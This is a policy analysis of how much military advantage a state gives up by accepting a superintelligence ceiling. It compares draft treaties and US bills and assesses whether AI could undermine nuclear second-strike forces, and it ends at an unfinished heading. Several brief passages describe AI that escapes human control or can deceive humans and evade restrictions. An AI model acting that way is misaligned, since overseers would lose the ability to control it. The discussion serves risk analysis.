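# The military value of superintelligence and the cost of agreeing to a ceiling

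## Superintelligence, ceilings and the idea of a decisive advantage

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including research and strategy. Nobody has built it, but several American companies intend to. Governments have begun to ask how it would affect the balance of power, since a system able to find new drugs could presumably also design weapons, plan military campaigns and break into foreign networks. A superintelligence ceiling (or "ceiling") is an agreed limit on AI capability, or on the work that leads to it, set below superintelligence. AI below the limit is still allowed. A state that accepts a ceiling gives up possible gains in military power, income, health and science. Before signing, its government would want to know how large the military gain might be.

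Writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It is unclear whether a ceiling would permit such a model. This matters for the estimate because much of the writing on military effects concerns AGI or powerful AI, and a state that accepts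 a ceiling gives up only the gains it cannot get from permitted systems.

### How a ceiling differs from a pause

A pause on all frontier AI would stop companies from training anything more capable than today's best models. A ceiling would let them continue up to a set level of capability, so armies and hospitals would still benefit from each improvement below it. A state would therefore give up only the capabilities above the ceiling, whereas under a pause it would give up everything beyond the present level. A looser proposal is to "pace" automated AI research, which would mean controlling its speed without necessarily setting a ceiling. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to do this through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

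The best-known public call for a ceiling is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) explains that they want controllable tools for health, energy and other specific problems to go ahead, and do not want to slow AI down in general. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By June 2026 the institute counted 134,015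 signatures. In a US poll that it published with the Statement, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The Statement leaves nearly all of a defence ministry analyst's questions unanswered. It sets no measurable level of capability and gives no guidance on what a government should do if a rival carries on.

No ceiling is in force in late 2026, although draft treaty and bill texts exist and the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May. President Trump's public position, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is less clear that China is in the same race. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes AGI as a rising priority in Beijing but not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Nor does every American who wants to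 stay ahead of China want superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A ceiling would leave much of that competition in place.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Claims about the military value of superintelligence mostly depend on what it could do to nuclear deterrence. A state deters an adversary by making it expect to lose more from attacking than it could gain. Nuclear powers do this with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and be used to retaliate. The weaker side can deter the stronger with fewer weapons, provided enough of them would survive. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an all-out war with China, which the United States might eventually win but will not risk because it could lose a major city. States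 therefore put great effort into hiding their weapons. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding missile submarines as a central part of their deterrence. Adversaries can even come to see the survival of each other's forces as a shared interest. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to work towards removing the incentives for a nuclear first strike, partly by giving priority to "highly survivable systems".

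### From world domination to military superiority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces how the idea then entered the debate over an AI race, often without the term. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote of "robust military superiority".

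Mateusz treats these as restatements of Bostrom's idea, but Amodei's, at least, seems different. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to combine its superiority with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that supported its strategy. A state that could dictate terms would not need to make that offer. Superiority means being stronger than one's rivals, perhaps much stronger, while they keep some power to refuse.

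Policy papers of 2025 and 2026 use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" more directly, to mean a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading power that can neutralise any adversary quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then maintain an unassailable world order. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a similar definition, in which an actor gets its way across all levers of power and keeps that position indefinitely.

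Katzke and Futerman use a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", for military power over states that lack superintelligence. This advantage need not be permanent. They argue that superintelligence would confer it only under two conditions. First, military capability has to jump too quickly for rivals to keep up by building their own systems, or to see the danger early and interfere. Second, the jump has to undermine an opponent's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues use the nuclear condition to separate two tiers of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries in many settings, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would make that deterrent ineffective as well.

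| Term | What its holder could do | Does it require overcoming nuclear deterrence? | Does it have to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust military superiority (Amodei, quoted by Mateusz) | Outmatch rivals' armed forces | Not specified | No, though Amodei hopes it will |
| Subnuclear dominance (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Project power widely and subdue adversaries | No | Not specified |
| Decisive military advantage (Katzke and Futerman) | Prevail over states without superintelligence | Yes | No |
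| Strategic monopoly (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Decide the fate of its rivals | Yes | Not specified |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Patell and Guest) | Get its way across all levers of power | Yes, if any rival has a second-strike force | Yes |

An analyst should identify which row a claim belongs to before valuing it, because evidence that AI would win more battles supports the weaker terms but is little support for the strongest. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Mateusz adds a political doubt. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but in his judgement it failed in all three to get the political outcome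 it fought for. These wars are a good reason not to equate strength with control, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence, whose supposed advantage would be much larger. None of the three opponents had nuclear weapons, so the wars also cannot settle whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

The prospect of a decisive advantage can shape policy even if such an advantage turns out to be impossible. Foreign governments may fear that a rival is about to gain one and use it to end their independence, and Patell and Guest worry that enough fear could tempt those governments into a preventive attack. Using a simple two-country scenario, Pruet and colleagues reason that a lagging state has little motive to attack if its rival's AI improves gradually, but a much stronger one if a small lead could suddenly become decisive.

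### Two kinds of value, and who else has the technology

The civilian value of AI is what a state expects to gain from it in income, health and science, and its security value is what the state expects to gain in military power, deterrence and intelligence. If a superintelligent system discovers a cancer drug, the drug's value to one country hardly depends on who else has it, because patients there recover just as well if a rival country has it too.

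A way to track submarines is different, because two rivals that both had it might well be less secure than before its discovery. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. If only one state had the resulting sensors, it could threaten its rival's second-strike force while its own submarines stayed hidden. If both had them, each could find the other's submarines, and neither second-strike force would be safe.

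Security value depends on the rival far more often than civilian value does. In Katzke and Futerman's phrase, "Advantage is necessarily relative." But some civilian gains also come from being ahead, and some military gains can benefit both sides. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines the possibility that an early lead in AGI becomes lasting economic dominance, which would raise a country's income and also put it ahead of its rivals. A military warning system that produces fewer false alarms could make both countries safer.

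The analyst therefore has to compare how much military power, deterrence and intelligence the state expects to have without a ceiling and with one. The difference is the security value the state forgoes by agreeing to the ceiling. A single estimate of what superintelligence is worth cannot replace this comparison, because that worth depends on which states have superintelligence.

Some invented numbers show how much it can change. Put a state's security today at 0, and suppose that a working ceiling would keep it there. Let sole possession of superintelligence be worth +100 to this state, sole possession by its rival −100, and possession by both 0. Suppose that without a ceiling the state has a 50% chance of being the only one to get there and its rival a 30% chance, with a 20% chance that both do. The expected security value of going without a ceiling is then

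0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = 20.

An adviser who reported that superintelligence was worth 100 would have overstated how much security the state would give up under the ceiling by a factor of five. If the state is behind instead, the 50% and the 30% are swapped, the result is −20, and the ceiling makes the state more secure. Even the 0 for possession by both may be too high, given the effect of both sides being able to track submarines.

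These cases all assume that whoever builds superintelligence controls it. Amadori and colleagues call the view that the first builder will gain overwhelming power the "dominance doctrine", and contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humans will lose control of the system and everyone will lose, including its builder. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without enabling any state to prevail over the rest. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that a state racing to build a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would itself be threatened by that system if it lost control of it. The analyst's list of possible owners therefore needs one more entry, for a superintelligence that no government commands. Its value to the state that built it could be far below −100.

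## Fixing what the ceiling forbids and what it leaves

A state that agrees to a ceiling forgoes only the military value above it, so the estimate starts with the difference between what its armed forces could do with superintelligence and what they could do with the AI the ceiling still allows. The latter depends on the wording of the agreement, and three texts from 2025 and 2026 show how much it can vary: a draft treaty, a US bill to ban superintelligence, and a looser US bill that would begin with testing.

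Proposed ceilings limit AI models by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do. To work out how a ceiling would affect targeting or logistics, an analyst has to know which kind of model each function relies on. A drone can often recognise a vehicle with a small specialised model, whereas software that drafts plans for a headquarters probably needs a large general one. A ceiling may therefore stop the planning software from improving without affecting the drone.

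Restrictions on military use, unlike a ceiling, limit what a commander may do with AI, however capable it is. According to Gizmodo, the HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff unveiled in June 2026, would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do and prohibit some uses of AI involving nuclear weapons and mass surveillance. A country could adopt such a law with or without a ceiling, so any military disadvantage from it does not belong in the estimate.

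### A draft treaty that limits computing power

The strictest text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers consider a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, however, so they limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP):

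- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP is prohibited.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, any training that is still legal needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, training needs no approval.

These are low limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. But Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, so their ceiling is far below superintelligence and in practice close to a pause.

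A limit on computing power does not by itself stop AI capability from growing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model that would take about nine times as much computation to train today. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that advances general AI or would make the agreement harder to verify, but it allows models for specific applications. How far military AI could improve under the treaty depends heavily on how well this research ban works.

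The draft's articles on training and chips do not exempt armed forces. Each party promises not to conduct prohibited training or permit it within its jurisdiction. The coalition's technical body could authorise exceptions for safe activities, and the draft names self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. The body could presumably add a military use, but either the United States or China could veto the decision, so China could block an exception for American autonomous drones.

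The ceiling would affect small models least. A model that picks out vehicles in drone footage probably takes less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so an army could keep retraining it without approval. Logistics and planning tools built on a large general model from 2025 could also keep running, but the army could not replace that model with a much better one.

Adapting a large model to military data would be awkward even where the draft permits it. Suppose an air force wants to train one on classified surveillance images, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It would have to report all its training code and data, give the technical body's staff supervised access to the images, and wait for a Chinese inspector to approve the run in person. The draft includes protections against copying and disclosure, but many defence ministries would probably still rather do without the model. The analyst should count that loss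 even though the training is legal.

The rules on chips would affect deployment too. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might need to be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours, a condition that a warship at sea could hardly meet. Smaller clusters could stay undeclared because they are too slow for prohibited training. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. They could still run many existing models for a unit in the field.

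### A ban on dangerous abilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would bind only the United States, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also require a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department towards international agreements. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still useful to an analyst because it defines the systems it bans by their abilities, which the draft treaty avoids doing.

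The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work, or if it could devise and successfully carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader because it included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of domains. The word "match" would bring in AGI, and with it a military planning system that was only as good as experienced staff officers.

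The bill would also ban systems well below superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

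Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Schlangen is hostile to the bill, but the argument relies on the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, their ceiling is below the present frontier. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which could also be true, since a small model that forecasts demand for spare parts has none of the listed abilities.

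It matters to armed forces that this list covers systems for what they can do, whatever their owners use them for. A general model that a headquarters used only to write orders and check supply plans would still be banned if it could also hack into computers. Small models for drones, targeting and surveillance would mostly fall outside the ban. A weapons laboratory would lose any system able to help design a nuclear warhead, even one far short of superintelligence.

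The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. According to Stan, the pause would last until the new department had enough staff and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon could carry on. In their summary, Sanders and Casar applied the ban to any "person or entity" and mentioned no exception for the armed forces. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless the statute indicates otherwise, so the analyst would have to check the bill's definitions. But even if government laboratories were exempt, the companies that supply most of the Pentagon's advanced models would presumably not be.

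A military exemption would reduce the security value given up, but it would also undo much of the ceiling. A rival would have no reason to stop if American military laboratories could carry on. An exemption also wouldn't make sense to people who want a ban because they expect humans to lose control, since moving the data centre to a military base would not remove that danger. One British legislator who wants to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

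### A looser bill that starts with testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, or S. 2938, would start with a federal testing programme for advanced AI rather than a ceiling. According to Congress Docket, advanced AI generally means systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is 100 times the draft treaty's limit, and crossing it would trigger tests instead of a prohibition. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes classified evaluations, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and fines of at least $1 million a day for anyone who deploys an advanced system without complying.

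Armed forces could therefore go on improving AI for targeting, drones, logistics, planning and surveillance. The requirement applies to deployment "in interstate or foreign commerce". This wording might exclude a model the government built and used itself but cover one it bought from a company. Even then, the supplier would have to put the model through tests, which could delay its deployment but would not necessarily prevent it.

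The bill would forgo almost no security value until Congress went further. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would have to develop options, including nationalisation, for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The options' military effects would be very different, because prevention would create a ceiling, whereas nationalisation could make the US government the owner of a superintelligence. An analyst therefore cannot give a single estimate of the security value forgone without saying which option Congress is likely to choose.

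### What armed forces already do with AI

Military AI is already in operational use. According to Just Security, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, published in March 2026, revealed that the US military has used AI in targeting since at least 2019. It used the Maven Smart System, software that helps staff find and select targets, including in the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS. An article on Newswav reports that the US military used AI extensively in its 2026 campaign against Iran, with Maven as a key tool.

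The Pentagon's official position leaves room for weapons to become much more autonomous, as long as humans have some involvement. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in early 2026 that the Pentagon did not want AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Congress had also set few limits by the middle of the year. Just Security counts five senators who introduced military AI bills in May and June, before the Senate took up its annual defence bill.

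These cases establish that AI targeting is in use, but an analyst cannot judge from even extensive use how much it helped. A ministry would also need to know how many more targets its staff could process in a day, how many of those were wrong, and whether the extra strikes changed the course of the campaign. It should take these figures from its own operations if it can, because a supplier has an interest in overstating the benefit.

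Whatever Maven contributed in Iran was possible without superintelligence. The United States would keep that contribution under the draft treaty and S. 2938, but might lose some of it under the Sanders and Casar bill if Maven relied on general models with precursor abilities.

### The adoption limit

Armed forces get much less from a new model than people might expect from its test results. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said in an interview for the OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, meaning how well armed forces absorb it into the way they work. A navy that buys a planning system has to clear it for secret networks and connect it to data held in many older systems. It then has to train officers to use the system and decide who must approve a plan that the software mostly wrote. Better AI does not automatically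 make any of this quicker.

Maven's history fits Danzig's view. The Baghdadi raid, a single operation, took place in October 2019, more than six years before the Iran campaign. The software and models also improved in that time, so slow adoption cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the United States had the money and a strong motive to move faster.

A state that accepts the ceiling gives up less security in the early years because armies can adopt AI only so fast. An army still learning to use 2026 models would probably gain little from superintelligence in the first year or two after it arrived. Meanwhile, it could gain a lot by making better use of the permitted AI it already owns.

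A superintelligent system might remove some of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of earlier systems, because it could write the software that connects old databases, train the officers and redesign the procedures. Some of its products would also need few users. Equipping every brigade with a new planning system means retraining thousands of people, but a small team might operate a new undersea sensor or cyberweapon. It therefore seems best to discount the military value of superintelligence heavily for slow adoption in logistics and staff work, and much less in weapons research.

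### Sorting military functions

The table below sorts military functions by the AI they would need. It assumes a ceiling just below superintelligence. The entries in the last two columns are judgements, and reasonable analysts will disagree about some of them.

| Function | Available now | Likely below the ceiling | Plausible only above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Software that helps staff find and select targets | Faster and more accurate target lists that need fewer people to check them | Finding well-hidden targets from evidence that no human analyst could piece together |
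| Drones | Navigation, and tracking of a target that an operator has chosen | Large groups that divide up tasks and keep working under jamming | Tactics that even a capable opponent could not anticipate |
| Logistics | Forecasts of demand for fuel and spare parts | Largely automatic planning of supply and repair | Little, because ships, ports and stocks set the limit |
| Planning and staff work | Summaries, draft orders and comparisons of options | Most staff work, at the level of good officers | Strategy far better than that of the best human commanders |
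| Surveillance | Sorting images and flagging changes | Continuous watch over many more places | Tracking forces that now escape detection, by combining very faint signals |
| Weapons research | Help with code, simulations and technical literature | Much faster work on known types of weapon | Decades of progress across many fields within a few years |

A high ceiling would limit logistics the least. Even a perfect plan cannot unload a ship faster than the port's cranes allow, and permitted AI could probably find most of the savings. Weapons research is the hardest to classify. The tenfold acceleration of undersea sensing that Pruet and colleagues imagine might not need superintelligence. If permitted AI could achieve it, a ceiling would neither deny the state those sensors nor protect its submarines from a rival's.

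The draft treaty's lower ceiling would rule out much of what the middle column lists for planning and weapons research, because those uses require general models better than those of 2025. More of the drone entries would remain possible, provided that small models could do the work. The Sanders and Casar bill might also rule out some of the first column.

### Two errors in the subtraction

The first error is to credit superintelligence with gains that permitted AI would bring anyway. Advocates of a race can easily make this mistake because they tend to compare a future force equipped with superintelligence to today's force. The proper comparison is with a future force that has spent the same years improving under the ceiling.

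Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Let 100 stand for a country's military effectiveness today. Suppose that in ten years it would reach 200 with superintelligence and 160 with the AI that a high ceiling allows. The loss is then

200 − 160 = 40.

An adviser who subtracted today's 100 instead would report a loss of 100, two and a half times the correct figure. These figures hold only if the country would succeed in building superintelligence. They cover its own forces and leave out the ceiling's effect on its rivals.

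The opposite error is to assume that today's military AI would stay free to improve under a strict ceiling. Suppose that a low limit on training holds the country to roughly its present models, and that it reaches only 120 in ten years by learning to use them better. The loss is now

200 − 120 = 80.

Someone who took the figure of 160 from the high ceiling would report only half of the true 80-point loss. Of those 80 points, 40 come from freezing ordinary military AI rather than from giving up superintelligence, and the country could in principle get them back under an agreement with a higher limit.

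The adoption limit reduces only part of the loss. If the armed forces could absorb only half of what superintelligence adds beyond permitted AI within the ten years, they would reach 180 instead of 200. The loss would then fall from 40 to 20 under the high ceiling and from 80 to 60 under the strict one. Under the strict ceiling, the 40 points lost to the freeze remain, because in this example the armed forces could have absorbed better permitted AI in time.

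Even 120 may be too high for some functions. Opponents repaint vehicles, build better decoys and change their radio habits, so a model that recognised them last year gradually gets worse at it. Under the draft treaty, an army could retrain its small models as often as it liked, but a Chinese inspector would have to approve each substantial update to a large model trained on classified data.

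## Testing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

The largest military gain anyone claims for superintelligence is the ability to disarm a nuclear rival by destroying or blocking its weapons so thoroughly that it could not retaliate. Without that ability, even a very strong state has to avoid threatening anything its rival would risk nuclear war to keep. In a 2026 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Russia as an example. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over the things that matter most to the Russian government.

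Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if second-strike forces survive, a United States that lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. If those forces do not survive, the winner could dictate terms to everyone. The analyst therefore needs to estimate how likely a disarming strike is to work, and how much of that likelihood depends on AI above the ceiling.

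### The case that it could

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no advantage in numbers, but its sensors, guided weapons and aircraft were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

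Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to open a gap of that size within a few years, because billions of automated scientists could do a century of military research in under a decade. He argues that nuclear weapons would not save the side that was behind. Better sensors would find road-mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

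The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead wins battles, but much weaker evidence that it could disarm a nuclear power, because even a few failures could be disastrous for the attacker. The coalition could have missed several hundred Iraqi tanks and still won, but an attacker that misses one missile submarine may lose dozens of cities. The war also provides a counterexample, since coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and a survey commissioned by the US Air Force later found no firm proof that they had destroyed any.

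Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious. They list inventions that might end nuclear deterrence but do not estimate how likely any of them is. Their examples include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile shield. They also allow for inventions nobody has thought of, because they see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research rather than as a single weapon.

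Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has worked through the engineering in more detail. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that an attacker would have to do six things at once:

- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the missiles in fixed silos
- stop the victim from firing while the attack is still on its way
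- intercept whatever survives
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Pimpale thinks that deterrence has lasted because doing all this costs too much, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer version of the case, assumes only AI systems that can do most programming and routine office work, with one country well ahead of the other. Because this scenario does not require superintelligence, a ceiling might leave a disarming strike within reach of both sides.

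Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and their bombers at known airfields. Only a handful of submarines at sea would then be hard to find. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, whereas leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. But a government that saw the danger could remove much of this advantage by sending its launchers and more of its submarines out on patrol.

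### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most nuclear forces to find. Winter-Levy explains that they patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they make very little noise compared with the sea around them. They are so quiet that some have collided with one another. Each could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to find every one.

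To track submarines, a superintelligence would probably have to combine several kinds of sensor. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface, which satellites with imaging radar may be able to detect through cloud. Satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, might detect a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale admits that both methods would give only occasional sightings, and that the attacker would need underwater drones to follow each submarine continuously. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* also suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of these drones. At present most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances.

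If AI sped up research tenfold, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, undersea sensing would advance fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the last Columbia-class submarine's service life before that submarine began its first patrol. This result depends heavily on the size of the speedup. If AI sped up the research only threefold, the field would make thirty years' progress by 2040 instead of a hundred. The example also concerns only scientific knowledge. A navy that learned in 2036 how to build a better sensor would still have to manufacture it, deploy it across whole oceans and protect it from sabotage. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation until 2028.

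Magnetic sensing is one candidate for a breakthrough. A submarine's metal hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconductors can detect very small disturbances. But existing superconductors need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues describe early efforts to find warmer superconductors with AI, but had seen no confirmed breakthrough by February 2026.

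Specialists on submarines are mostly sceptical. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found a real but incremental improvement only where AI processes the sound picked up by passive sonar. Stefanick (2025) expects measures that protect missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, and thinks the submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. The defender can add noise, jam sensors, or send out decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China can also keep their submarines in defended waters near home.

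The historical evidence is less favourable to the sceptics. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the United States was much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars believed. Winter-Levy attributes the American success at sea partly to the noise of Soviet submarines and partly to geography, because the submarines had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was also slow to adapt.

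A forecast of 20 safe years would offer little reassurance if it was based on research at roughly the usual pace, because at ten times that pace the attacker would do 20 years' worth of research in two. Protective measures could advance just as quickly, but only if the defender had comparable AI. Stefanick's forecast is therefore much stronger evidence about two rivals with similar AI than about two rivals of which only one has superintelligence.

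### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China put some of their long-range missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. To find them, an attacker would need frequent satellite images and software that could pick out a launcher among millions of other vehicles. It might have the software fairly soon. Winter-Levy believes the United States already collects more data than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on. A satellite constellation that could watch every launcher continuously would take much longer to build.

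In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and that area grows quickly with the time since the last sighting. Ten minutes after a sighting, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the attacker could correct its aim until two minutes before impact, the area would fall to about 13 square kilometres, and the attacker would need far fewer warheads.

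The defender's countermeasures are cheap by comparison. A truck that drove twice as fast would force the attacker to cover four times the area. Lalwani also mentions netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on satellites to open gaps in coverage. Most of these measures take little time and don't require advanced AI, so the defender has a better chance of keeping up on land than under the sea.

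Even a strict ceiling might permit the kind of small specialised model that can recognise trucks in images, so a state that accepted the ceiling might give up little of the improvement in tracking launchers.

### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defence would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, but present defences could stop only a few warheads. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, and their failures were independent, it would stop about 96% of the warheads it engaged, but it would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads. A single submarine could launch up to 200.

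Pimpale's remedy is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could reach missiles from any direction. They would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, not counting launch and replacement, but only $10 billion at $100,000 each, which either superpower could easily afford. Pimpale uses both prices only as illustrations, but they show how much the scheme depends on AI making hardware cheap.

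The evidence for such large savings is thin. Pimpale cites two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration and sales. Even if AI eliminated both categories, the companies would still spend the remaining 31% to 51% on production and components, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Tenfold savings would require large cuts in production and component costs too. Pimpale expects these, and gives the example of a navigation device that sells for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such cuts are plausible for some components, but less so for fuel, metals and launches.

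Building an effective shield would take years. Winter-Levy cites a possible American programme of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The robot factories Aschenbrenner describes could shorten the time considerably. Meanwhile, the rival could build more missiles, add cheap decoys, make its missiles change course in flight, or shoot at the interceptors. It would probably have some warning, because 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be hard to disguise.

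### Disrupting command

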